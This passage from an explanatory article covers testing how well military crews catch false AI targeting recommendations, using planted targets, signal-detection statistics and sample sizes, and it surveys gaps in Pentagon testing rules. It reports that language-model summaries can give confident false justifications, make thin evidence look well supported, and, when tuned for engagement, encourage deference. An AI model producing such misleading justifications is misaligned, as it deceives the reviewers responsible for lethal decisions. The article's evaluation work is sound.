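As in the formula for randomised smoothing, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The crew's d′ is about 1.7, where 0 means that it cannot tell real targets from false ones. Suppose that under time pressure the crew rejects only half of the false targets. If the share of real targets it rejects also falls, to 4%, d′ is still about 1.7. The crew has become more lenient, and stricter instructions might restore its catch rate. If it instead rejects 15% of the real targets, d′ falls to about 1.0. The crew has then become worse at telling real targets from false ones and needs more time or better information.

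#### Changing the pressure and the confidence

Testers should run the exercise at the pace the army expects in war and again with ample time. They should also vary the confidence the software displays, for example by showing the same false target at 60% to some reviewers and 95% to others, chosen at random. If reviewers catch fewer of the false targets shown at 95%, the displayed number is weakening the check, and the army might do better to hide it. Some reviewers should see the cases without the software's recommendations. If they reject 85% of the false targets and reviewers who see the recommendations reject 67%, the recommendations account for the difference.

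Each extra condition makes the test larger. Testers need about 136 independent decisions on planted targets in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 67% to 50%. Testing two speeds at two levels of confidence creates four conditions, which require about 540 decisions in total.

The proportion of false targets also affects the result. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In this test, one recommendation in ten is false. If the figure in the field is one in 100, the crew will probably catch a smaller share there. Testers could plant fewer false targets over a longer period, or keep planting them after the system enters service. In live operations, separate software would have to block any strike the crew approved on a planted target, and testers would have to prove first that the block works.

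The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what a system does, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. It does not set a minimum share of false positives that users must catch, or require tests with planted targets. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to measure how closely operators scrutinise recommendations at wartime speed.

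### When software writes the case for a target

Maven's older detectors draw a box on an image. A language model can add a paragraph explaining why the object in the box is a command post, with coordinates and references to intelligence reports. This could help a reviewer by gathering scattered information in one place. But CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) warns that language models can produce confident-sounding errors and false justifications, and can make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

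A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. For example, three reports might label a building a barracks, all based on the same ten-year-old database entry. If a model's summary cites all three, the claim looks well supported, though there is only one piece of evidence. To discover this, the reviewer would have to trace each report to its origin, which is the work the summary is meant to save.

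Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those questions tested recall of training data. A model in a targeting system would normally work from supplied documents, so its error rate could be much lower, and newer models may also do better. A tester would need to measure the error rate on the intelligence reports that the system uses.

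An army can learn little about its reviewers from existing tests of language models. Opinio Juris points out that these tests rarely cover people working under stress in a military hierarchy, or anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. It adds that developers tune many models to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference.

The planted-target test needs only small changes to cover model-written summaries. Testers could show some reviewers a false target with a plain box and others the same target with a summary, then compare the catch rates. They should also check every statement in a sample of summaries against its source and count the unsupported ones. A third group of reviewers could receive a summary that must include the best evidence against the target and the date of each original source. If that group catches more false targets without rejecting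 more real ones, this kind of summary is a better way for the army to use the model.

Few rules require any of this. The manual excludes generative AI. Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that recommends targets, and in *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise the lack of scrutiny of such software. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of release, and a new board can waive testing requirements not set by law. In May the department increased the number of companies cleared to supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox and a department-wide team to evaluate models, but by August both deadlines had passed and neither existed.
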